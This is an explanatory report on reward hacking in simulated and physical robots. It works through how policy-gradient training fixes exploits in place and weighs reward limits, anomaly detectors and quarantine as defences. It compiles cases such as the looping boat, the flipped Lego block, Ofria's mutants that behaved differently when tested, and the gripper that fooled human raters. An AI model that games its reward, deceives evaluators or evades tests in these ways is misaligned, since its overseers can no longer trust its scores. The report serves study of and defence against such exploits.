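# Reward exploits in robots and simulated bodies, and whether reward limits, anomaly flags and quarantine prevent them

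## Rewards, returns and how a learning robot finds an exploit

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right behaviour. The program receives a number after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make those numbers larger. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk, grasp and balance, often in simulation first, because a simulated robot can fall many times without damage.

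The reward is only a numerical stand-in for what the engineers want. Training sometimes produces an exploit, a behaviour that scores very well but does not do the task. Three fairly simple safeguards are to limit the reward, flag results that look odd, and keep suspicious experience out of training. Whether they work depends on how the robot learns an exploit.

### A simulated walker and its reward

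One example is *Walker2D*, a standard practice task in Gymnasium, a public library of simulated environments. The robot is a flat, two-legged figure with seven body parts and six hinged joints, and its task is to walk to the right. The program that controls the robot is the agent, and everything else, including the robot's body, is the environment.

The state is the full condition of the simulated world at one moment. The agent receives an observation of the state, by default 17 numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and joints, and the speeds at which all of these change. It then outputs an action, here six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each joint. The simulation advances 0.008 seconds and the cycle repeats. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

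The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network whose weights the training algorithm adjusts. During training the policy is normally a little random, so it produces slightly different torques from the same posture. The agent explores through this randomness.

After each step the environment returns a reward. For the walker the formula has three terms:

reward = 1 (if the robot is upright) + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

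The robot counts as upright if its torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high and leans no more than one radian (about 57 degrees) either way. The episode stops if the robot leaves either range. The last term discourages thrashing only slightly, because it comes to 0.006 per step with all six joints at full torque.

Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, rather than any single reward. A walker that stands still for eight seconds collects a return of about 1,000. One that moves steadily at one metre per second collects about 2,000. One that falls after a hundred steps collects a little over 100.

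Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, notes that practitioners frequently try to maximize the undiscounted return and use the discount only when they estimate how good a situation is.

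### The proxy and the objective

The walker's reward formula measures speed, torso height, lean and torque, but not whether the body is walking. A body that skids on one foot with its torso a metre off the ground earns within a few thousandths of a point of what a proper walker earns at the same speed, and it earns more if skidding is faster.

The intended objective is what the designers want, in this case walking. The proxy reward is the formula the agent trains on. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses R for the proxy and R\* for the intended reward. The agent never observes R\*. An exploit is behaviour that earns a high return under R but fails under R\*.

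The proxy itself may also differ from what its authors thought they had written. The walker has one of the simpler reward formulas in use, but according to Gymnasium, a bug before version 5 gave the robot the upright bonus even on steps when it was not upright. Since a fall ends the episode by default, the bug added only about one point per fall and probably did no harm.

"Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" are both common names for exploiting a proxy, and this report treats them as synonyms, as do Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*. Definitions differ slightly in what they apply to. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Opryshko and colleagues apply "reward hacking" to a policy update that raises the expected return under the proxy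 reward R and lowers it under the true reward R\*. "Hackability" is a formal property of the two reward functions themselves, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises as the existence of two policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits caused by a flawed reward signal from those caused by an environment with too few constraints, such as a simulator with a physics bug. The distinction matters mostly for deciding whether to change the reward formula or fix the simulator. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

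Tampering with the reward signal is different from exploiting the reward formula. A skidding walker really does move forward, and the formula gives its speed correctly. If a physical robot could knock its speed sensor so that it read five metres per second while the robot lay on the floor, the measurement would be false. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any reward function physically exists somewhere, on a computer or in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the real world may be able to alter it. The term "reward hacking" can cover both kinds of behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", the older term for an agent that stimulates its own reward channel, and its examples include an imaginary cleaning robot that disables its vision so that it finds no messes.

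### How training fixes an exploit in place

The learning step is simple enough to follow by hand. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, sets out the family of algorithms known as policy gradient methods, which work in a loop. The agent runs some episodes with its current policy. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that each action taken becomes more or less likely, in proportion to a score:

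change in weights ∝ (return − average return) × (direction that makes the action more likely)

The average in this formula is called a baseline. Subtracting it makes learning less noisy without changing the expected update. The update then makes actions from above-average episodes more likely and those from below-average episodes less likely. A finer version compares each action with the average for its situation, and the difference is called the action's "advantage".

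Suppose a half-trained walker earns an average return of 10. In one episode, a chance sequence of torques throws it into a skid and it earns 40, a surplus of 30 over the average. An ordinary good episode that earns 12 has a surplus of 2, so the lucky episode gets fifteen times the weight in the training update. The update makes every action in the lucky episode more likely, including those that had nothing to do with the skid. Repetition corrects this, because the irrelevant actions also occur in low-return episodes, while the skid keeps occurring in high-return ones.

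A toy calculation shows how quickly a policy can learn an exploit. Suppose the policy chooses once per episode between walking (return 10) and skidding (return 40), and starts with a 1% chance of skidding. After an episode with a skid, the policy gradient rule for a two-way choice raises the log-odds of skidding by α × surplus × (1 − p), where p is the current chance of skidding and α is the learning step size, here 0.05. The table counts only these updates.

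| Skid episode | Chance of a skid before | Average return | Surplus of the skid | Surplus of an ordinary walk | Chance of a skid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 10 | 30 | 0 | 4% |
| Second | 4% | 11.3 | 28.7 | −1.3 | 15% |
| Third | 15% | 14.5 | 25.5 | −4.5 | 34% |
| Fourth | 34% | 20.3 | 19.7 | −10.3 | 50% |

The skid starts as a rare accident, but after four encounters the robot has an even chance of doing it. Real training uses far more episodes and usually smaller updates, but it follows the same pattern. The fifth column shows the effect on walking, which earns 10 throughout. As the skid raises the average, an ordinary walk falls below it, so the update starts to suppress walking and the robot unlearns the task.

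A robot can learn an exploit even when another behaviour would earn more reward. A skilled gait might earn 60, but a walker that currently averages 10 is nowhere near that gait, and the exploit's 40 is a large improvement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical paper on policy gradient training, makes the related point that a bad output whose proxy reward lies between the current average and the reward of the best output can stall the policy nearby and slow its progress on the true reward. An exploit that a fully optimised agent would abandon can therefore still waste a lot of training time.

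Value-based methods also learn exploits, but through a different process. They learn to predict the return that follows each action, then prefer the actions with high predictions. Many of them keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the algorithm samples repeatedly. One lucky step can therefore feed many updates, even after its episode has ended.

An alarm on unusual returns would flag the episode that earned 40 against an average of 10, which is also the episode that the learning rule amplifies most. But that episode may not be an exploit. The walker's return will jump in the same way the first time it manages a proper stride, and an agent that never earned a surprisingly high return would learn little. Krakovna and colleagues place undesirable tricks and welcome inventions on a single spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. Dharna and colleagues likewise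 trace breakthroughs and exploits to the same optimisation process.

### Three defences

A bounded reward stays within a fixed range at every step. The simplest method is clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. If the designers clip the walker's speed term at 2, a simulator glitch that flings the robot forward at 50 metres per second counts as 2. Designers can also pass the reward through a curve that flattens out towards a maximum, or give only 1 for success and 0 for failure. Even with at most 3 points per step, a 1,000-step episode can still reach 3,000. A return cap limits the total for the episode, however long it runs. In the toy example, a return cap of 15 would shrink the first skid's surplus from 30 to 5.

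An anomaly detector is a program that flags episodes or policies that differ from a reference set taken as normal. It may use only the return. If past returns average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, an episode with a return of 40 is ten standard deviations above the mean. It may also compare behaviour, such as the walker's joint angles, with that of a trusted policy, one whose conduct the designers know and accept. A detector can also check individual steps. Opryshko and colleagues train a model to predict the reward of each step, and a closer check is triggered when the gap between the predicted and observed reward exceeds a set threshold. A flag by itself doesn't change the training. A flag on legitimate behaviour, such as that first proper stride, is a false positive.

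Quarantine keeps flagged experience from influencing the deployed policy. Designers may discard the experience, hold it for human review, or use it to train a separate copy of the agent that is never deployed. Opryshko and colleagues' method discards it. When a step looks surprising, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent, trains one with the new step and one without it, and scores both using its current estimate of the return. If the copy trained with the step scores lower, the algorithm keeps the step out of the replay buffer and restarts the episode.

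### What it would take to prevent exploits reliably

A defence that sometimes helps is easy to find. "Reliably" is a stronger word, and it seems fair to break it into three requirements.

The defence must miss few exploits over a whole training run, not just within each episode. If a filter catches each skid independently with 95% probability, and the walker skids twenty times during training, the chance that the filter catches every skid is about 36%. Each miss also makes the next skid more likely, as the table shows, so misses become more common.

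A defence must also leave the robot's performance largely intact. A filter that rejects everything unusual would block every exploit, but it would also prevent the walker from learning to walk. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate episodes would produce about a thousand false positives in a run of 100,000 episodes, and these may include some of the episodes from which the robot had most to learn.

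Opryshko and colleagues prove a conditional version of both requirements for their filter. Let ε be the largest error in the algorithm's estimate of the intended return across the policies it compares. The filter always rejects a step if learning from it would lower the intended return by more than 2ε, which they call safety. It never rejects a step if learning from it would raise the intended return by more than 2ε, which they call permissiveness. The usefulness of this result depends on ε being small, which they say is not guaranteed in general.

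Finally, the defence must work on exploits that nobody foresaw. This is the hardest of the three requirements and the most important, because a designer who already knows about the skid can rewrite the reward. The false assumptions behind an exploit are mostly, as Krakovna and colleagues put it, details that "simply never occurred to the designer". This requirement is also difficult to test. To score a defence, researchers need a measure of the intended objective that they hide from the agent. They usually get one by planting an exploit in a simulated task and leaving its bonus out of the hidden measure, but this means somebody has already thought of the exploit. The fairest trial available is probably to have one group build and tune the defence while another group chooses the exploits and tells the first group nothing.

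## Case reports from simulated bodies and games

Most evidence of unforeseen exploits is anecdotal. Typically, a researcher watches a video of a trained agent doing something absurd, fixes the set-up and tells the story at a conference. In 2018, Lehman, Clune and colleagues published what they believe was the first collection of such stories, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind keep a public list, and in August 2026 Dharna and colleagues added 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way*.

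Many of the older cases involve evolutionary algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm generates a population of bodies or controllers, scores each one, copies the best with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The scoring rule, called a "fitness function", serves the same purpose as a proxy reward, and people get it wrong in much the same ways.

### Faults in the reward

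CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. The aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the score also rises whenever the player hits a target along the course. OpenAI put the game into an internal benchmark and used the score as the reward, which was standard practice with games.

The trained boat circled in an isolated lagoon instead of finishing the race. The lagoon had three targets that reappeared some time after a hit, and the boat timed its large circle to knock over each one just as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. According to the OpenAI post that Dharna and colleagues quote, it still scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

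To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a full race takes two minutes and passes 40 targets worth 100 points each, for a total of 4,000. A boat that instead circles a lagoon, hitting three targets every eight seconds, scores 4,500 points in the same two minutes, and it can keep circling after the race would have ended.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the boat's behavior as a case of poorly designed reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way to help an agent learn a long task. Dharna and colleagues consider the course's layout equally important. They think the boat probably would not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or if there had been no lagoon, but this is an untested guess.

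In an older case with a similar fault, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for not falling over and for making progress towards the goal, but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in a stable loop around the goal, according to the short entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the DeepMind list.

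Suppose the loop is off-centre, so that the bicycle is 10 metres from the goal at its nearest point and 30 metres away at its farthest. Each lap then earns the reward for 20 metres of progress, with no penalty for riding back out. Riding straight to the goal from 30 metres away earns the reward for 30 metres only once, and the looping bicycle exceeds that total on its second lap. If the penalty for moving away equalled the reward for approaching, each lap would add up to zero. A mathematical theory supports this fix.

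The same pattern appeared in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where a team of agents fights small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shields, but the shields of one race, the Protoss, regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to finish off Protoss units, let their shields recover and then shot the shields down again.

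The boat, the bicycle and the StarCraft team all earned reward for an intermediate step that they could repeat for ever. The Lego exploit needed no repetition, because the reward measured the wrong thing. Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Lifting a block, placing it on another and letting go is fairly difficult, so the arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised its bottom face.

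If the two blocks are the same size, the red block's bottom face is one block's height above the table whether the block is correctly stacked on the blue one or upside down on the table. The height measurement was accurate but could not distinguish between these outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They warn that such conditions are easy to leave out.

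In the *Specification Gaming Examples* entry, the arm earned its reward once the block's bottom face passed a height threshold, whereas in the DeepMind post the reward depended on the height itself. A threshold reward can be bounded by making it a fixed amount, but this would not prevent the exploit, because the flipped block would pass any threshold that a stacked block passes.

Correcting the scoring formula does not always end the problem. Peter Krčah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. The usual result was a creature about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally the algorithm instead produced a tall, motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was already high. Krčah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground.

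Some of the next creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They scored nearly ten times better, still without jumping, by kicking the foot of the pole off the ground and toppling head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Karl Sims had encountered a similar exploit in 1994. He scored virtual creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to cover extra distance. He fixed this by letting each body settle before scoring began, so that the energy stored in a tall starting posture no longer counted.

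### Faults in the simulator

In other cases the score measures roughly the right thing, but the simulated world has faulty physics. Probably the clearest example is Robert Feldt's 1997 work evolving software to brake a plane as it lands on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good program stops the plane quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot.

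Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulated physics. Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of space, and a result too large for that space can roll over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does. The winning programs produced a force so large that the calculation rolled over, and the simulator recorded zero force and therefore a perfectly gentle landing.

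Better software has not eliminated this fault. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a 2021 case in which an agent controlling a simulated two-legged "cheetah" was rewarded for forward speed and caused an overflow error by spinning.

Simulated robots can also exploit the way a simulator handles collisions. Cheney and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator moved time forward in steps, and to save computing it used longer steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. The algorithm produced robots with only a few cells, and the lowest cells could sink into the floor during one long step before the program checked for a collision. The physics engine then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the added energy made the robots vibrate rapidly across the ground.

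Baker and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, which left little room for a mistake in the reward formula. An early version of the playground had no edges, so hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards indefinitely, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers.

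After the researchers closed off the playground, hiders learned to block doorways with boxes and seekers learned to use ramps to get over walls, as the researchers had hoped. Each team then found a way to exploit the simulated physics. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they were off the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box from a locked ramp, hold on to it and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle, which sent the ramps through the wall and out of the game.

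A learned simulator gives an agent even more to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one neural network to compress images from the video game Doom and another to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions. The monsters in Doom throw fireballs, but the controller found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way.

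The real game has no such trick. Ha and Schmidhuber, in the passage that Dharna and colleagues quote, give two reasons why the controller could exploit the model. It had access to the prediction network's internal state, which is a bit like letting a player read the game's memory. It could also steer into situations unlike those in the training data, where the predictions were wrong. A policy that relies on those errors scores very well in the model but fails in the real game.

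Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about a simulator fault in early StarCraft experiments. The agents ran outside the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player took over their units and fought fairly well. The reward rose because the team was winning, although the agents were no longer playing.

Whether a case counts as a reward fault or a simulator fault can depend on how researchers fix it. The StarCraft team changed what happened at the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues class the case as a fault in the environment. They note that they would have classed it as a reward fault if the team had instead penalised agents for leaving. The endless running in hide-and-seek could fit either category, because the researchers added both walls and a penalty for going outside them.

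The more important difference for the three defences may be how a faulty episode's numbers compare with those of a legitimate one. Feldt's programs earned the same perfect score as a perfect landing would have. A StarCraft victory is counted the same way whoever wins it. A limit on reward therefore has no excess to remove in either case.

### When a strange gait is a discovery

Simulations of walking robots, including the two-legged walker, usually end the episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed this rule from a simulated humanoid. Their algorithm, PPGA, searches for many different gaits instead of a single best one and sorts them by the fraction of time each foot touches the ground.

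The researchers expected some combinations to be impossible, such as walking without either foot ever touching the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and both feet off the ground nearly all the time.

Cully and colleagues (2015) had seen almost the same thing in a simulated six-legged robot. They wanted a large library of gaits, so that a robot with a broken leg or motor could quickly find one that still worked. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, kept the fastest gait it could find for each combination of foot contacts, including the one in which no foot ever touches the ground. The team thought no gait could do that, but the algorithm found one, and on video they saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

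Lehman and colleagues count the six-legged robot's gait among the valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected. But Dharna and colleagues say it is similar to the humanoid's slide, which they describe as an exploit.

Lehman and colleagues seem to be right here. An exploit has to fail the intended objective, and Cully's objective was to find varied gaits for a damaged robot. Walking on elbows could be the gait that a robot with broken feet needs. The humanoid's slide is harder to classify, but Batra and colleagues also wanted variety and had deliberately removed the rule that would have stopped it. Either movement would have been a failure if the team had wanted the robot to carry a tray of glasses.

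Both gaits would look extremely unusual to any detector that compares behaviour with a trusted walker. The detector could not identify the one that belonged in the library, because that depends on the purpose of the experiment, which does not appear in the joint angles.

### How people noticed, and what they changed

The table gives the first sign of trouble and the remedy for each case. "Not described" means the collections' accounts omit the point, though the original researchers may well have done something about the problem.

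| Case | Where the fault lay | First sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Reward | The boat's odd driving | Not described |
| Bicycle | Reward | Not described | Not described |
| Lego block | Reward | Not described | Extra conditions, suggested later |
| StarCraft shields | Reward | Not described | A patch, without details |
| Krčah's jumpers | Reward | Very tall bodies and a nearly tenfold better score | A new score after the towers; none described after the poles |
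| Sims's falling creatures | Reward | Not described | Time to settle before scoring |
| Aircraft landing | Simulator | Near-perfect scores almost at once | Not described |
| Soft robots | Simulator | Not described | More damping at the ground, a minimum body size and a new time-step rule |
| Hide-and-seek, endless running | Simulator and reward | Not described | Walls and a penalty for leaving |
| Hide-and-seek, surfing and lost ramps | Simulator | Not described | Not described |
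| Learned Doom model | Simulator | Monsters that never fired | Not described |
| StarCraft handover | Simulator | Watching the agents play | New rules at the boundary |
| Humanoid on its hips | Disputed | Foot contact near zero | None needed |
| Six-legged robot on its elbows | Disputed | A result in an "impossible" slot | None needed |

Sometimes an unusually good score revealed the exploit. Feldt became suspicious because his programs were too good too soon, and Krčah because the jumps had improved so much. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, an evolved agent found a sequence of moves that kept it on the first level, collecting points indefinitely. The best published score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. An alarm on unusual scores would probably have caught all three exploits.

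It would probably have missed the StarCraft handover. Foerster recalls that the rewards were going up and the team thought training was going as planned. They found the problem only when they looked at what the agents were doing. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise people who train in simulation to watch their solutions regularly. The advice seems sound, although a person can watch only a small share of the episodes in a long run.

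A result that looks like an exploit can also be legitimate. Babak Hodjat was testing an evolutionary system on a standard logic problem when it produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected that it exploited a bug in the scoring, but when they checked it on every possible input, it was always correct. The solution relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules, which made some of the missing rules unnecessary. A filter that automatically discarded suspiciously good results would have rejected this correct solution. Hodjat's team could check every case, which is impossible for a robot moving through a continuous world.

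Poor results can also reveal bugs. Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm when training suddenly began to take five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The controllers still reached the target by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. This behaviour did the task despite the bug, and a detector looking only for high returns would not have flagged it.

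In most of the recorded remedies, people changed the formula or the simulator after working out what was going wrong. These cases therefore provide little evidence about defences that have to work before anyone understands the exploit. One case involves something close to a quarantine, but it concerns self-copying computer programs rather than robots.

Charles Ofria was studying how self-replicating programs cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying rates began to rise again.

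The test environment always used the same inputs. Some mutants stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly outside it. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some mutants then randomized whether they performed the tasks that sped up copying. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it had to pass only once to enter the population.

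Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line in the normal environment and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. This replaced a single test on entry with measurement for as long as the programs ran. This was possible because copying speed is easy to measure. Designers of walking robots usually have no such direct measure of the intended objective, because if they had one, they would have used it as the reward.

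The story shows that selection can defeat a filter without any program understanding that the filter exists, because the programs that happened to pass left more copies. It doesn't establish how often this would happen with a robot trained by reinforcement learning, where the training algorithm and the filter would both work differently.

### What the three collections can support

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and made the contributors co-authors. Most of the accounts are therefore first-hand, which is a strength. But they were also selected for being surprising, and several have nothing to do with exploits, including a group about digital organisms that came to resemble biological ones.

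The DeepMind list is broader, but its sources are less consistent. Some entries cite peer-reviewed papers, while others rest on a YouTube video, a tweet or a comment on a discussion site. Krakovna and colleagues counted about 60 examples in April 2020, drawn from older lists and readers' contributions. The copy in *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the newest from 2021, so the live list may now be longer.

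Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts, representing the work of more than 100 people, by posting a call on social media and writing directly to researchers who they thought had a good story. They class 12 of the accounts as reward hacking. Six of these mainly involve faults in the reward or score, and six mainly involve faults in the environment. The rest of the accounts cover superhuman play, language models and scientific discovery.

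They count 16 of the accounts as newly documented, which is slightly too high. One of the 16 describes an image-translation network that hid information in its pictures, a finding its discoverers published in 2017. That account is also on the DeepMind list.

Adding the three totals together would count some cases more than once. Fourteen of the 62 entries in the copied list cite Lehman and colleagues, and the list also includes at least six of Dharna and colleagues' accounts. Sims's falling creatures appear in all three collections. Some people also worked on more than one collection: Lehman and Clune on the first and the third, and Krakovna on the list and the third.

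Retellings also lose details. The list quotes OpenAI as saying that endless running in hide-and-seek appeared "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving. Dharna and colleagues omit that it was rare, which is one of the few hints in these stories of how often an exploit occurred.

None of this matters much for whether exploits happen, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of exploit is possible, and the collections have many. They show that an agent can exploit a simple win-or-lose reward through faulty simulated physics, that a repaired reward formula can have a second flaw, and that a score can rise normally while the agent does the wrong thing. They also give designers a decent checklist, including whether the agent can repeat what it is rewarded for, whether a number can overflow, and what happens at the edge of the map.

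Such cases also make it hard to declare any environment free of exploits. Even after decades of play, the original developers of *Q\*bert* did not know about the scoring bug, though they had worked on a different version of the game. In a more recent case, Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. They used a reward model built with a language model to encourage exploration, and the agent reached an unprecedented success rate of 40%.

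The agent stayed on the first level, where it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make every monster change its appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the success check accepted it. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that their agent found it because it explored more effectively. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' argument that a better algorithm can find intricate exploits that a poorer one misses.

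These cases don't show how often exploits happen, because nobody knows how many projects they came from. Sixty cases would be a rate of 10% among 600 projects but 0.01% among 600,000. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. They may be right, but they had asked people for surprising stories, so they could have received many even if such behaviour were rare.

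The true number of exploits is probably much larger than the recorded number. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers normally report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. A researcher who fixes a simulator bug and then gets a good result will usually report only the result. Exploits that seem dull or that nobody notices also go unreported. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, although the answers would still depend on what people notice and remember.

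Collections of anecdotes are weakest as evidence about defences, because they include the exploits that got past a defence but not the ones it prevented. If a team clips its rewards and the clipping happens to make a physics glitch worthless, the robot learns to walk and the team never discovers the glitch, so nobody reports it. Finding out how many exploits a reward limit stops requires training the same agent on the same task with and without the limit, and scoring both versions on the intended objective.

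## Case reports from real hardware, cameras and human judges

A physical robot cannot exploit simulator bugs by sinking into the floor between two time steps, or by overflowing a number to turn a huge force into zero. But a badly written reward does as much harm on a real machine as on a simulated one. Real robots also need sensors, and sometimes people, to judge how well they did, and both can be wrong.

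### A Lego robot that learned to reverse

Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether Lego's robot kits were suitable for teaching the subject. Vamplew ran Sarsa, a value-based learning algorithm, on board a robot for two tasks, and the results differed between them.

*Specification Gaming Examples* describes a robot that was rewarded for staying on a marked path and could turn left, turn right or move forward. It learned to back along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, rather than drive along the path and steer around the curves as one would expect.

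This can happen if each turn runs one wheel backwards. A left turn followed by a right turn then leaves the robot facing the same way, but slightly further back.

Suppose the robot earns one point for every step on the path and an episode lasts 500 steps. A robot that follows the path but slips off on the curves for 5% of the steps earns 475 points. One that avoids the curves by moving around on a straight section earns 500. A robot that followed the whole path perfectly would also earn 500, so neither a reward limit nor an alarm for unusual returns could distinguish the two.

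Measuring distance travelled along the path would expose the shuffle immediately, but a sensor that only detects the line under the robot cannot measure that distance. The entry doesn't describe how Vamplew discovered the problem, though a toy robot reversing along a straight line is fairly easy to notice.

### An oscillator that was really a radio

The other hardware case involves a circuit rather than a robot. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, which turns a steady power supply into a regular wave. Dharna and colleagues recount the experiment.

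The researchers used an "evolvable motherboard", a grid of electronic switches that connects plug-in parts such as transistors. Each setting of the switches makes a different real circuit. They left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing, to see whether evolution could find another physical property to use.

The score gave a circuit credit for producing any measurable signal, for matching a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and for holding that frequency steadily. Credit for any signal served as an intermediate step because the first random circuits were unlikely to produce anything like a regular wave.

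Evolution produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score. When the researchers viewed its output on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, they saw the frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, rather than generating a wave itself.

The scoring rule sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a signal that held steady that long and then drifted could still score well. A longer sample would have caught this particular signal, but perhaps not every signal the circuit could pick up, because some radio transmissions are very steady. Moving the board to another building might have been a better test, because a real oscillator would have kept working there.

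A reward limit would have failed here for the same reason as with the Lego robot, and an alarm on high scores would also have gone off for a genuine oscillator. The researchers could tell that this circuit was not one because the oscilloscope showed them something the score did not measure.

Dharna and colleagues point out that the exploit was possible only because the circuits were physical. Someone simulating the motherboard would be unlikely to include the computers across the room. Using real hardware therefore prevents an agent from exploiting errors in a simulator's physics, but lets it exploit physical effects that nobody modelled. It is unclear which gives an agent more to exploit.

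Neither case involved a large neural network or anything close to modern computing power. Evidently, a learner doesn't need to be very capable to find exploits on hardware, although two examples aren't enough to show how often simple learners find them.

### The gripper in front of the camera

Many goals are hard to put into a formula, so some researchers have a person judge the result instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. OpenAI's post about this work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

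The robot was almost certainly simulated. Christiano and colleagues ran their robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the OpenAI post shows the gripper in an animation. The abstract of *AI Finds A Way* could easily give readers a different impression, since it mentions "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks". The case is still relevant to real robots because the trick depends on the camera and the viewer, and a real arm could do the same.

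A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or says that they can't compare them. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to assign a reward to each step. The agent trains on the predicted reward while the comparisons continue.

To fit the predictor, Christiano and colleagues assume that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B depends on the total predicted reward of each clip, R_A and R_B:

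chance of preferring A = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If A and B have equal total rewards, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A's total is 2.2 points higher, the chance is about 90%. Training infers the rewards from people's choices, so when they choose A nine times out of ten, the predictor learns to score A about 2.2 points above B. This figure leaves out a small correction for careless answers.

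If raters prefer a real grasp to an empty gripper nine times out of ten, and the camera trick looks just like a grasp to them, the predictor gives the trick and the grasp the same reward, 2.2 points above an empty gripper. Hovering in front of an object takes much less fine control than closing a gripper round it, so the agent will probably learn to hover first. Once it can hover reliably, learning to grasp won't increase its reward.

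Christiano and colleagues correct for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. That correction doesn't help here, because the raters watching the gripper were all making the same mistake. Random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but more comparisons would only have reinforced this one in the predictor.

The illusion works because a single camera image contains little information about depth. A 10-centimetre-wide gripper half a metre from the camera looks as wide as a 20-centimetre one at one metre. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge distance.

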